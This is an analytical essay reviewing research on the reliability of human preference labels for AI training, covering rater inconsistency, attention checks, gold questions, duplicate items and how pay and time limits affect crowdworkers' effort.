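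*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while they labeled preferences. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters. This hints that raters form some opinions on the spot, since going back and forth could be a sign of indecision, but a difficult pair would also produce both the back-and-forth and the disagreement.

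In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference labels contain both non-attitudes and constructed preferences, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They would train cautiously on constructed preferences, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight.

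### Similar questions, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets to find out how common the problem is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with chatbots and score each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each score the same 150 user prompts for harm, from 0 to 100.

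Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 for identical prompts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

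Neither percentage measures how often raters change their minds. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs consisted of the same answer to the same prompt. Nearly all the others were different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to score differently.

The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with no explanation for the difference. The average gap across all candidate pairs in PRISM was 23.7 points. If the consistent four fifths of pairs were typically 7 points apart, the inconsistent fifth would have to be about 91 points apart on average.

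The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a different problem, because it counts some sensible judgements as inconsistencies. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to score higher in four of those pairs. In a pair about a school's student records, for example, they thought the prompt that asked about more personal details was worse. By the appendix's definitions, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, which make up 44% of the inconsistencies counted.

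A stricter and more informative count in the same paper covers the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Raters' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two about a nuclear reactor. One rater gave 100 to a request to override the reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

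Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this rater responded to the wording instead of the meaning. But someone who knows little about reactors could take the request for more power as ordinary engineering, and might give the same 100 and 0 a week later. The raters as a group also scored the version with the alarms 15 points higher. The pair shows that non-experts can miss a danger in technical language. This is a serious problem for harm labels, but it is a different problem from raters changing their minds.

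### The exact repeats

The paper's best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by the conversation's topic, how good the answer was, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

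| Class | Cases | Average gap | Example and the scores one rater gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (the rater misread the answer or the task) | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
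| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the table can't show how often raters are inconsistent. A rater who gave the same greeting 80 points three times would not appear in it.

The classes also depend heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues decided beforehand that generic content gives nobody a basis for a preference, so it was almost automatic that all 18 cases about greetings and other generic exchanges ended up as non-attitudes. That makes this result weak evidence that the categories are meaningful, though the researchers take it as a sign that they are. Nobody asked the raters for their reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

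Raters may have scored some of the repeats at the same time. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, raters saw two replies from the same model together and scored both. In one of the 44 cases, a reply to a thank-you mentions tips on "better investing your money" and received scores of 100 and 50. A reply this specific is unlikely to turn up word for word in two separate conversations, and more likely appeared twice on one screen. If so, the gap is still odd, but the rater didn't change their mind over time. They may have used the sliders to pick a winner because the screen seemed to require one.

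The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 may have a similar explanation. Raters saw up to four models' opening replies at once, and someone who used the slider to rank them would score the same greeting differently depending on what appeared beside it. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's numbers so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones, and they acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise within each person's ratings. Pairwise choices avoid part of this noise, because a rater who is 30 points harsher on Tuesday than on Monday may still prefer the same answer on both days.

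The 44 cases also give little support to the claim that unstable answers are especially common on questions of value. Greetings and factual questions account for 26 of them and value-laden questions for only four, even though PRISM encouraged people to discuss values and controversies. However, chatbots repeat themselves more when they answer a greeting, so a search for exact repeats was likely to find mostly greetings.

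### Consistency and harshness

Averaging many labels cancels out random error, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't correct for inconsistent raters, because those raters are also more lenient. They split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

The measure behind this split compares each rater's scores on related prompts and uses no repeated items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for equally large random sets of prompts that the same rater had scored. A ratio near 0 means that the rater scored everything in the theme alike, which the researchers treat as consistency. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within the theme vary as much as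 scores on randomly chosen prompts.

But a careful rater should score the prompts in a theme differently if some are worse than others. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and drew the final 150 from these. Suppose two raters each score four prompts about child safety, from mild to severe, and four harmless prompts on other subjects. Both give every harmless prompt a 5. The harsh rater gives the safety prompts 95, 97, 99 and 100, for a ratio close to 0. The lenient rater gives them 20, 50, 80 and 100, for a ratio of about 0.8. By this measure the lenient rater is far less consistent, though both raters might repeat their own scores exactly a week later. The 13-point gap may therefore mean only that lenient raters distinguish more between mild and severe requests.

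Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To test this, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the dividing line. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain the 18.6%, but the two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the figure may combine both tests. If so, removing inconsistent raters accounts for only part of it. Li and colleagues also deliberately favored borderline prompts, on which a slightly different panel can easily reach a different verdict.

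Filtering by this ratio could remove real opinions. It would mostly exclude lenient raters, and leniency partly reflects raters' backgrounds and politics. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores. A client that kept only the "consistent" half would get stricter labels without knowing whether they were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

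### Is it just carelessness?

Raters who don't read will contradict themselves even if they have opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inattention doesn't explain all of these results, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and because it varies with the wording and the type of content.

The paper's point about attention checks is weak because it gives no separate inconsistency rate for raters who passed. A rater can pass a check and then pay little attention to the next greeting, since a greeting is where a sensible person would stop concentrating.

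How the gaps vary with content is better evidence. Two random scores from 0 to 100 are more than 30 points apart about half the time. Only 5% of raters had a gap that large on the Goldman Sachs questions, so at most about one rater in ten scored those at random. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters had a gap that large, and the same amount of random scoring would explain only 5 of those 24 percentage points. Unless raters became much more careless when the text was technical, most of the reactor gaps need another explanation, such as the wording or the raters' lack of knowledge.

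Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether a client could screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and psychological test scores predicted almost nothing about a rater's inconsistency ratio. Of the variation that remained, about 11% came from lasting differences between raters and 51% from differences between harm themes. A background questionnaire would therefore be a poor filter. But the share for themes would also be large if some themes contained a wider mix of mild and severe prompts, so the result is weak evidence about who would change an answer to an identical question.

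### A steady misreading

Some labelling work is almost perfectly repeatable. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the new labels matched the old ones more than 99% of the time. The paper points out that a second person might still have labelled the phrases differently.

A rater can give the same answer every time and still not measure what the client wants. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which different raters may take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Suppose a rater who takes it to mean supportive compares two answers about baking sourdough. The rater will choose the one with the sympathetic opening, this week and next. If the client wanted the advice most likely to make the loaf rise, and the other answer gave it, the label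 is wrong both times. Repeating the item will not reveal the problem, because the rater has read everything and has a real, stable preference. If most raters on the project interpret the word the same way, agreement between them will also be high.

If only some raters read it that way, the result looks like a difference in taste. A developer might then train a separate model for each group, when clearer instructions would have removed the disagreement. Psychologists look for such misreadings by finding the items on which groups of raters disagree even though they judge most other items alike. If two groups agree about factual answers but disagree whenever one answer is sympathetic, they may understand "helpful" differently. They may also understand it the same way but value sympathy differently, and the labels alone can't show which. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing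 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements.

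## Measuring attention and paying for it

Interviews can show a client how raters understand "helpful", but a rater who gives thoughtful answers in an interview can still click at random the next day. To check whether a rater is reading, a client can compare the rater's labels with an expert's, with the rater's own earlier labels, or with known answers. The client can also tie pay to the resulting score, which gives raters a reason to read more carefully but also to look for easier ways to get the same score.

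### A rater who sometimes tosses a coin

*How Humans Help LLMs* describes each rater with a single number, the attention rate η. On each item, the rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. A rater who judges carefully can still disagree with the majority. If 70% of people would prefer answer A after reading both answers, a rater who judges carefully picks A with probability 0.7. A rater with η = 0.8 therefore picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

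Those 4 percentage points are the only effect of inattention on this pair's results. A single vote for B doesn't show that a rater was inattentive, because 30% of careful raters also vote for B. The client has to add up small differences over many items, and the number of items it needs depends on what it compares the labels with.

The model simplifies attention in two ways. It keeps η the same for every item, regardless of length or difficulty, and it treats careless labels as random, with no bias toward long answers or answers shown on the left side of the screen.

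### Checking against an expert

In an expert check, the client picks some of a rater's items at random, has a manager or senior rater label them too, and counts the matches. Suppose a careful rater would choose A with probability p and the expert would choose A with probability q. They match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 + c)/2 if c stands for 4(p − ½)(q − ½). A coin toss matches the expert half the time whatever the expert chose. Averaged over all items, the match rate is therefore

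η × (1 + c̄)/2 + (1 − η) × ½ = (1 + c̄η)/2

The average of c, written c̄, measures how firmly the expert and a careful rater lean toward the same answers. It is 1 if they always choose the same answer, and 0 if either is evenly split on every pair. On a pair where each would choose A about 72% of the time, c is about 0.2.

If c̄ is 0.2, a fully attentive rater matches the expert on 60% of items and a rater with η = 0.8 matches on 58%. A client that accepts a 5% risk of passing the second rater and a 5% risk of failing the first needs about 6,500 expert-checked items, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses 1,000 labels a week as an illustration. At that rate, the expert would have to relabel more than six weeks of the rater's work.

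The paper's own estimate is far lower, at 100 to 500 items on three of its four datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback). On the fourth, Skywork, it is much lower still because most pairs have a clear winner. These figures are a best case because they come from a mathematical limit that no test can beat, even a test given the exact share of people who would prefer each answer.

The limit is optimistic. For the 72% pairs, it is about 330 items. A test that counts how often the rater makes the majority's choice would need about 1,130 items, even if that choice were known for every pair. If the answers came instead from an expert who makes the majority's choice only 72% of the time, the test would need 6,500.

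The 100 to 500 range is also rough because nobody measured how people would split on these pairs. The researchers took the splits from a reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from human quality ratings for HelpSteer, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback.

Even a few hundred checks per rater per week would be hard to afford. The paper points out that a client who could pay experts to do these checks could pay them to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

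An expert check can also penalise careful raters. For example, a rater might understand "helpful" as supportive and choose the sympathetic answer 70% of the time, on pairs where the expert chooses the other one 80% of the time. Here c is 4 × (−0.2) × 0.3 = −0.24. With full attention, the rater matches the expert on 38% of these pairs, while random answers would match on 50%. If the client paid for matches, this rater would earn more by answering at random without reading, or by guessing what the expert prefers.

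### Checking raters against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes showing a rater some items twice. The client can use these duplicates instead of an expert's labels. This doesn't penalize a rater with unusual tastes, as long as those tastes are stable.

Careful raters sometimes change their minds, and the model represents this with a second number, δ. With probability δ, a careful rater's second label is no better than a fresh coin toss. Half of those tosses match the first label anyway, so careful raters contradict themselves δ/2 of the time. Careless labels match half the time. The overall match rate is

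η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of labels and a rater with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. The gap is 9 points instead of 2, and rates this close to 100% also vary less by chance, so about 110 duplicates are enough to tell the two raters apart with the same 5% risks.

The paper reports that duplicates beat even the best-case expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. This result comes from computer simulations with 10,000 trials per setting and assumed values of δ. The researchers gave no duplicates to real raters. In their main pay calculations, they set δ at 0.02, meaning that careful raters contradict themselves once in a hundred duplicates.

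The little direct evidence on preference labels suggests that δ is much higher than 0.02. In the memory study described earlier, raters repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they were all fully attentive, δ was 0.64. A rater with η = 0.8 would then repeat 64% of labels instead of 68%, and the client would need about 1,900 duplicates. The study was small, but 0.02 still looks optimistic for pairs without an obvious winner.

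The size of δ depends on why people disagree. If careful raters split 70 to 30 on every pair because each has a fixed preference, δ is 0 and duplicates work very well. If each rater instead wavers with the same 70 to 30 odds, a careful one repeats only 58% of labels and would match an equally wavering expert just as often, so duplicates would be no more informative than comparison with the expert's labels.

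Duplicates also can't separate η from δ, because the match rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A rater who repeats 86% of labels may be reading 80% of items with a δ of 0.1, or all of them with a δ of 0.28. A client could estimate δ from raters it trusts, but would then have to assume that the other raters have the same δ.

The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful with an item the first time will be careful with it again. If attention varies independently between readings, the labels match reliably only when both readings are careful, so η² replaces η. The rater with η = 0.8 would then repeat 79% of labels. Detecting inattention would take about 40 duplicates instead of 110, but a client using the original formula would estimate the rater's attention rate at 64% instead of 80%.

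### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose answer the client already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. Nearly every careful rater gives the same answer, so a mistake is much stronger evidence of inattention than it would be on an ordinary pair. If careful raters get 98% of gold questions right, a rater with η = 0.8 gets 88% right, and about 65 questions are enough to distinguish them.

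| Check | Assumed behaviour of a careful rater | Matches at η = 1 | Matches at η = 0.8 | Checked items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Leans the same way as the expert, but weakly (c̄ = 0.2) | 60% | 58% | About 6,500 |
| Duplicates | Contradicts an earlier label 5% of the time (δ = 0.1) | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Duplicates | Contradicts an earlier label 32% of the time (δ = 0.64) | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |
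| Gold questions | Misses 2% | 98% | 88% | About 65 |

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, chosen by two criteria. The answer must be certain, because on an evenly split question the client can't tell a thoughtful minority view from a random click. The question must also look like ordinary work, because raters who can spot the gold questions can make an effort only on those.

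To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to score both answers in every pair and keep the pairs with the most lopsided predictions. On most of the six datasets they tested, the answer with the higher score matched the existing label in more than 90% of the most lopsided tenth of pairs. One of the six datasets had labels from GPT-4 rather than from people. Even an error rate of a few percent is a problem for questions that decide people's pay, and the researchers suggest that experts review the candidates before they are used.

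The two criteria also conflict. The researchers want gold questions to follow the same distribution as the rest of the data, but most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are close to an even split. A pair that everyone judges the same way is unusual in such a dataset, and an experienced rater may learn to recognise one.

### The Prolific experiment

Surveys often use a different method, the instructed check, which tells people which option to select. Anyone who reads it will get it right, but it looks nothing like a normal question. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Prolific with 90 raters, who had to choose the safer of two answers to prompts such as how to smuggle weapons across a border.

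Each rater judged nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions, on which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. All raters knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs by comparing the raters' choices with the dataset's existing labels.

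| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both checks | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold questions are better at identifying good raters. The direction of the result makes sense, but the evidence is weak. With seven pairs, the two gaps of 11.1 and 7.0 points amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a pair. The text gives no significance test for the 4.1-point difference between them. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 5 points, even if exactly half the raters in each arm had failed, which would make the comparison most precise.

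Two questions are also too few to sort raters well. A rater who answers by coin toss passes both a quarter of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 passes both about 81% of the time.

The gap may partly reflect judgement rather than attention. Real gold questions require the same skill as the other seven pairs, so a rater with an unusual idea of what is safe could read everything and do badly on both. An instructed check measures only whether the rater noticed and obeyed the instruction. In the published version of the task, one of the two instructions was to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online. A rater who read everything and still chose the safer answer, as the task required, failed the check. On the other check, about harvesting endangered species, the instructed answer was also the safer one, so a rater could pass without noticing the instruction.

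The researchers also suggest that real gold questions may encourage raters to take more care, but the gaps can't show that. A fairer test would compare the overall accuracy of the two groups of 45, including the raters who didn't pass.

### Why a bonus pulls effort down to the threshold

Both papers treat pay as a problem between a client that can't see η and a rater who chooses it. The client's payoff is its gain from attention, which depends on how much inattentive labels harm the trained model, minus what it pays the rater. The rater values the pay but dislikes the effort of reading, and each further step toward full attention takes more effort than the last. The rater also dislikes risk, and would take a certain $15 over an even chance of $10 or $20.

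The simplest scheme is to pay a bonus to everyone who passes a test. Suppose δ = 0.1 and a client shows each rater 100 duplicates, paying the bonus for at least 85 matches. A fully attentive rater is almost certain to get it, a rater with η = 0.9 gets it 97% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 gets it 68% of the time.

A fully attentive rater can therefore stop reading one item in ten and lower their chance of a bonus by only 3 percentage points. Ignoring a second item in ten lowers it by about 30 more. Unless the bonus is very large or reading takes almost no effort, it makes sense for the rater to read less until the risk of failing starts to matter, which happens a little above the threshold. Raters far below the threshold have little reason to improve slightly, since they would still fail.

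Adding more checks doesn't solve this, because luck affects a longer test less and a rater can work closer to the threshold with little risk of failing. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the rater's safety margin above the threshold shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the margin about sevenfold. A client that wants an attention rate of 95% therefore has to set the threshold just below 95%. If it sets the threshold at the lowest rate it would tolerate, it will get roughly that rate.

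The alternative is linear pay, which rises by the same amount for every match. There is no threshold above which a rater can make less effort without losing pay, so a bit more attention always earns a bit more money.

### What the proofs establish

The papers compare each scheme with an ideal in which the client can observe η directly. In practice, the rater's pay depends on a score that luck affects, so a rater who dislikes risk wants extra pay to compensate. That extra pay is the client's loss relative to the ideal.

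*How Humans Help LLMs* proves that a client's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with linear pay, where n is the number of checks. It also proves that no pay scheme can improve on the 1/n rate. If a client goes from 100 checks to 400, its loss falls to a quarter of its earlier level with linear pay but only to about 44% with a bonus. Liu and colleagues extend the bonus result from counts of matches to a wider class of scores, including ratings of answers that raters write themselves.

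Frick, Iijima and Ishii published an earlier proof in favour of bonuses in 2023. They showed that the loss from a bonus shrinks exponentially as checks increase if a rater can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. If the only options are attention rates of 80% and 95%, a threshold between them separates the two almost perfectly given enough checks. In the newer papers, raters can choose any level, including one just above the threshold, and the loss no longer shrinks exponentially. This assumption seems closer to real work, because a rater can always skip one more item.

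Liu and colleagues point out that linear pay gives the client less control over how attentive raters are. A client who offers a bonus knows that raters who try for it will settle near the threshold. Under linear pay, a rater who finds reading tedious will settle at a lower attention rate than one who enjoys it, and the client doesn't know how tedious each rater finds it.

The proofs show how fast the loss shrinks but not how large it is. In one example in *How Humans Help LLMs*, where δ is 0.02 and the ideal attention rate is about 94%, the loss with linear pay is roughly 0.0123 divided by the number of duplicates, and the client's ideal gain is about 0.30 in the same units. With ten duplicates, the client's gain would be less than half a percent below the ideal, so a better pay formula could add very little.

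The choice of check matters more. Under the same assumptions about effort and risk, each match on an expert check with c̄ = 0.2 provides so little information about attention that pay has to vary sharply with the match rate. By a rough calculation, with 100 checked items, chance would typically change a rater's pay by about as much as the average payment. Few people would accept this contract, and the client would need roughly 70 times as many expert checks as duplicates with δ = 0.1 to achieve the same loss.

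All of this depends on raters disliking risk. If they care only about their average earnings, the paper shows that linear pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks. *Double or Nothing* (2014), an earlier proposal for paying crowd workers according to their answers to gold questions, defends the assumption that workers care only about the average, arguing that they do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. That argument is reasonable when each task pays a few cents. It is less convincing when one test decides a week's bonus or whether a rater stays on the project. Finding out how raters respond to such pressure requires field evidence.

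### Passing without reading

A rater who always picks the longer answer gives every duplicate the same label and so scores 100%, while a careful rater with δ = 0.1 scores 95%. Any scheme that pays for matching duplicates would pay the first rater the most. The coin-toss model doesn't cover this rater because it assumes that careless labels are random. Reversing the order of the two answers doesn't catch the rater, because the same answer is still longer.

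Gold questions can catch raters who habitually pick the longer answer if the shorter answer is sometimes correct. Using a reward model to choose the questions may not produce enough of these cases. A reward model that has learned from earlier labels to favour length will tend to be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer is also better. The client would have to look by hand for pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

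Memory also inflates the score on duplicates. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes the ideal rater as one who remembers every preference, but a rater may remember only which answer they clicked. Someone who picked the longer sourdough answer at random on Monday and recognises the question on Tuesday can pick the same answer again without having read either one. Leaving more time between duplicates reduces this problem, but also gives careful raters more time to change their minds.

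Another weakness of gold questions is that raters can share them. In *All That Glitters Is Gold*, a study of other crowd work, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed that cooperating workers can defeat the method because a client has a limited number of gold questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a journal article on the same attack, describes a system that exploits this limit to infer which questions are gold. Workers pool information through a browser plug-in and a server. The system still works when the client shuffles the questions or generates new ones automatically.

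Checco and colleagues found that workers who used it spent more time on the questions flagged as gold but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This may not hold for preference labels, because reading two long answers takes much more effort than many crowd tasks.

Some clients test workers openly instead. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) studied gold questions that workers are meant to notice, in a task where they marked objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and regularly during the work maintained quality better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. The client in that task knew where the objects were, but many preference pairs have no agreed answer to give as feedback.

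Even a secret gold question reveals little about how a rater handles close pairs, because a rater can often get an obvious pair right after reading one line. In Liu and colleagues' second model of inattention, the rater perceives every difference in quality as smaller than it is. A rater who perceives only half of each difference chooses A 62% of the time on a pair where 73% of careful raters choose A. On a pair as obvious as the gold questions in the Prolific experiment, the same rater is still right 99% of the time. In the coin-toss model, a rater who guesses on half the items (η = 0.5) would miss a quarter of those questions.

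Duplicates drawn at random from ordinary work include close pairs, so they can catch a rater who skims. If 30% of pairs are obvious and the rater guesses at random on the rest, 65% of the labels will match. But a rater who skims for obvious mistakes and picks the longer answer when none stands out will pass both the gold questions and the duplicates.

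## How pay, time limits and job insecurity affect effort

Raters who skim often earn more per hour than raters who read. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a research project on learning from human feedback, paid crowd workers $0.25 for each pair of answers and aimed for $15 an hour, which allows one minute per pair. A rater who needs 90 seconds earns $10 an hour, while one who decides in 20 seconds earns $45.

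Hourly pay removes this reward for speed, but clients then tend to set a minimum pace. OpenAI paid the raters in its early summarisation project by the hour and kept only those who worked fast enough. The form of payment can matter as much as the amount. Mao, Kamar and colleagues found in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that payment schemes of similar cost produced work of different quality and changed how long people spent on it.

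No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to different pay rates or time limits and compared their preference labels. The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues varied the type of check, not the size of the bonus. Most evidence on pay therefore comes from experiments on other online work. Most evidence on time limits and job insecurity comes from raters, who can describe their conditions but can't measure the quality of their labels.

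### Higher pay

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published a much-cited experiment in which they paid people online to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. According to *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, The Penn Gazette's account of a talk by Watts, each person worked at one of three pay levels without knowing it. Better-paid people did more work, but their work was no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggested that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others.

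If preference labelling works the same way, a client that pays more per pair will get more labels from each rater but not better ones.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reported a different result from 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker received a base payment of $0.50 to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers also received an unconditional $1 bonus. Others received the $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The average total payment was $0.97 with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

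The unconditional bonus helped even though workers would get it without trying harder. Ho and colleagues think that workers weren't sure of getting it. On Mechanical Turk, a client could reject poor work, and the worker then lost the payment and part of a public approval rating. The researchers tested this explanation by telling some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

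On this account, higher pay improves work because it gives people more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments did not detect the effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions made clear what the client would accept. That plausibly reconciles the results, but it is an interpretation of other people's experiments.

The size of the bonus also mattered. A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect, and workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered. The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less. Requiring workers to find 25% of the mistakes that others found worked about as well as requiring 75%, although the 25% result could more easily be due to chance. Requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

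Cutting pay may do more damage than keeping it at a steady low rate. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus made no difference on its own. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and the quality of their work rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. Ho and colleagues note that the study had no group without a bonus and that even its smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so the first finding doesn't show that bonuses are useless. The second finding suggests that clients risk lowering effort and quality if they change the terms halfway through a project, including by shortening the time allowed per task, which is a pay cut for anyone who still needs the old time.

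### Whether more effort gives a better label

Ho and colleagues repeated their test on three other tasks. In each one, some workers could earn a $1 bonus for accurate work.

| Task | Workers | Link between time spent and quality | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute | More correct pairs than with any fixed payment |
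| Copying out handwriting | 220 | None found | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | None found | No significant effect |

The bonus helped on the tasks where people who took longer also did better. Workers copying handwriting were already right about 95% of the time without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech were right only about 75% of the time, but extra effort doesn't help much when they can't understand the speaker's accent.

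Preference labelling probably includes some tasks where extra effort helps and others where it may not. A rater who slows down is more likely to notice that one of two answers about sourdough wrongly recommends more salt. But a rater who can't decide which of two correct answers has the kinder tone won't necessarily judge better after another five minutes. A bonus may therefore improve labels more on technical questions than on questions of manner, which make up much of what general raters now judge.

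Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap pilot in which a client pays a few workers a fixed amount and plots their time against the quality of their work. A client could do this with preference labels by using gold questions or duplicates to measure quality. Even if slower workers did better, the extra time might not be the cause, because conscientious people may work both more slowly and more accurately.

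Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, varied pay on a task that had no correct answer. They offered 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign, which could take an hour. The workers chose which items about the candidates to open and then voted. Pay did not consistently affect how long they spent, how much they read, whether they passed attention checks or how they judged the candidates. A four-minute survey with a larger sample led to the same conclusion.

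One hint that low pay reduced attention came from two of the pop-up attention checks, where pass rates were 88.2% and 85.7% in the $2 group and 100% in the other groups. The published percentages and test statistics match two failures among 17 people on one check and one failure among seven on the other, which are too few to show a pattern. Andersen and Lau say their study may have been too small to capture an effect fully.

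This is probably the closest experiment to preference labelling, and it gives little reason to expect that doubling pay will make raters more careful. Its evidence is limited because nearly everyone passed the attention checks at every pay rate, the researchers couldn't tell good participation from bad, and nobody depended on the study to pay their rent. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* found that higher pay sometimes reduced the accuracy of workers' labels, though the experiment struggled to recruit enough people.

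Since most preference pairs have no known answer, a client may pay raters for agreement instead. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports a Mechanical Turk experiment in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. With preference labels, however, the same scheme would reward a rater who likes the short sourdough answer for choosing the long one whenever most people prefer it. Agreement would rise because raters had stopped reporting their own preferences.

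### Time limits

Time limits are common in this work, but almost everything known about their effects comes from workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025, recruiting them through social media and workers' networks, and interviewed 15 of them. People with complaints had more reason to take part. A sample like this can show what kinds of rules exist, but it can't establish that poor conditions are widespread in American data work, despite the Alphabet Workers Union's (2025) announcement that the results showed this.

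About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, though the video could last three hours. The worker said the company wouldn't pay for any more time. Telus workers reported a wage of $14 an hour, and at that rate someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $7 an hour.

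A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker was paid nothing for it. The same worker recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

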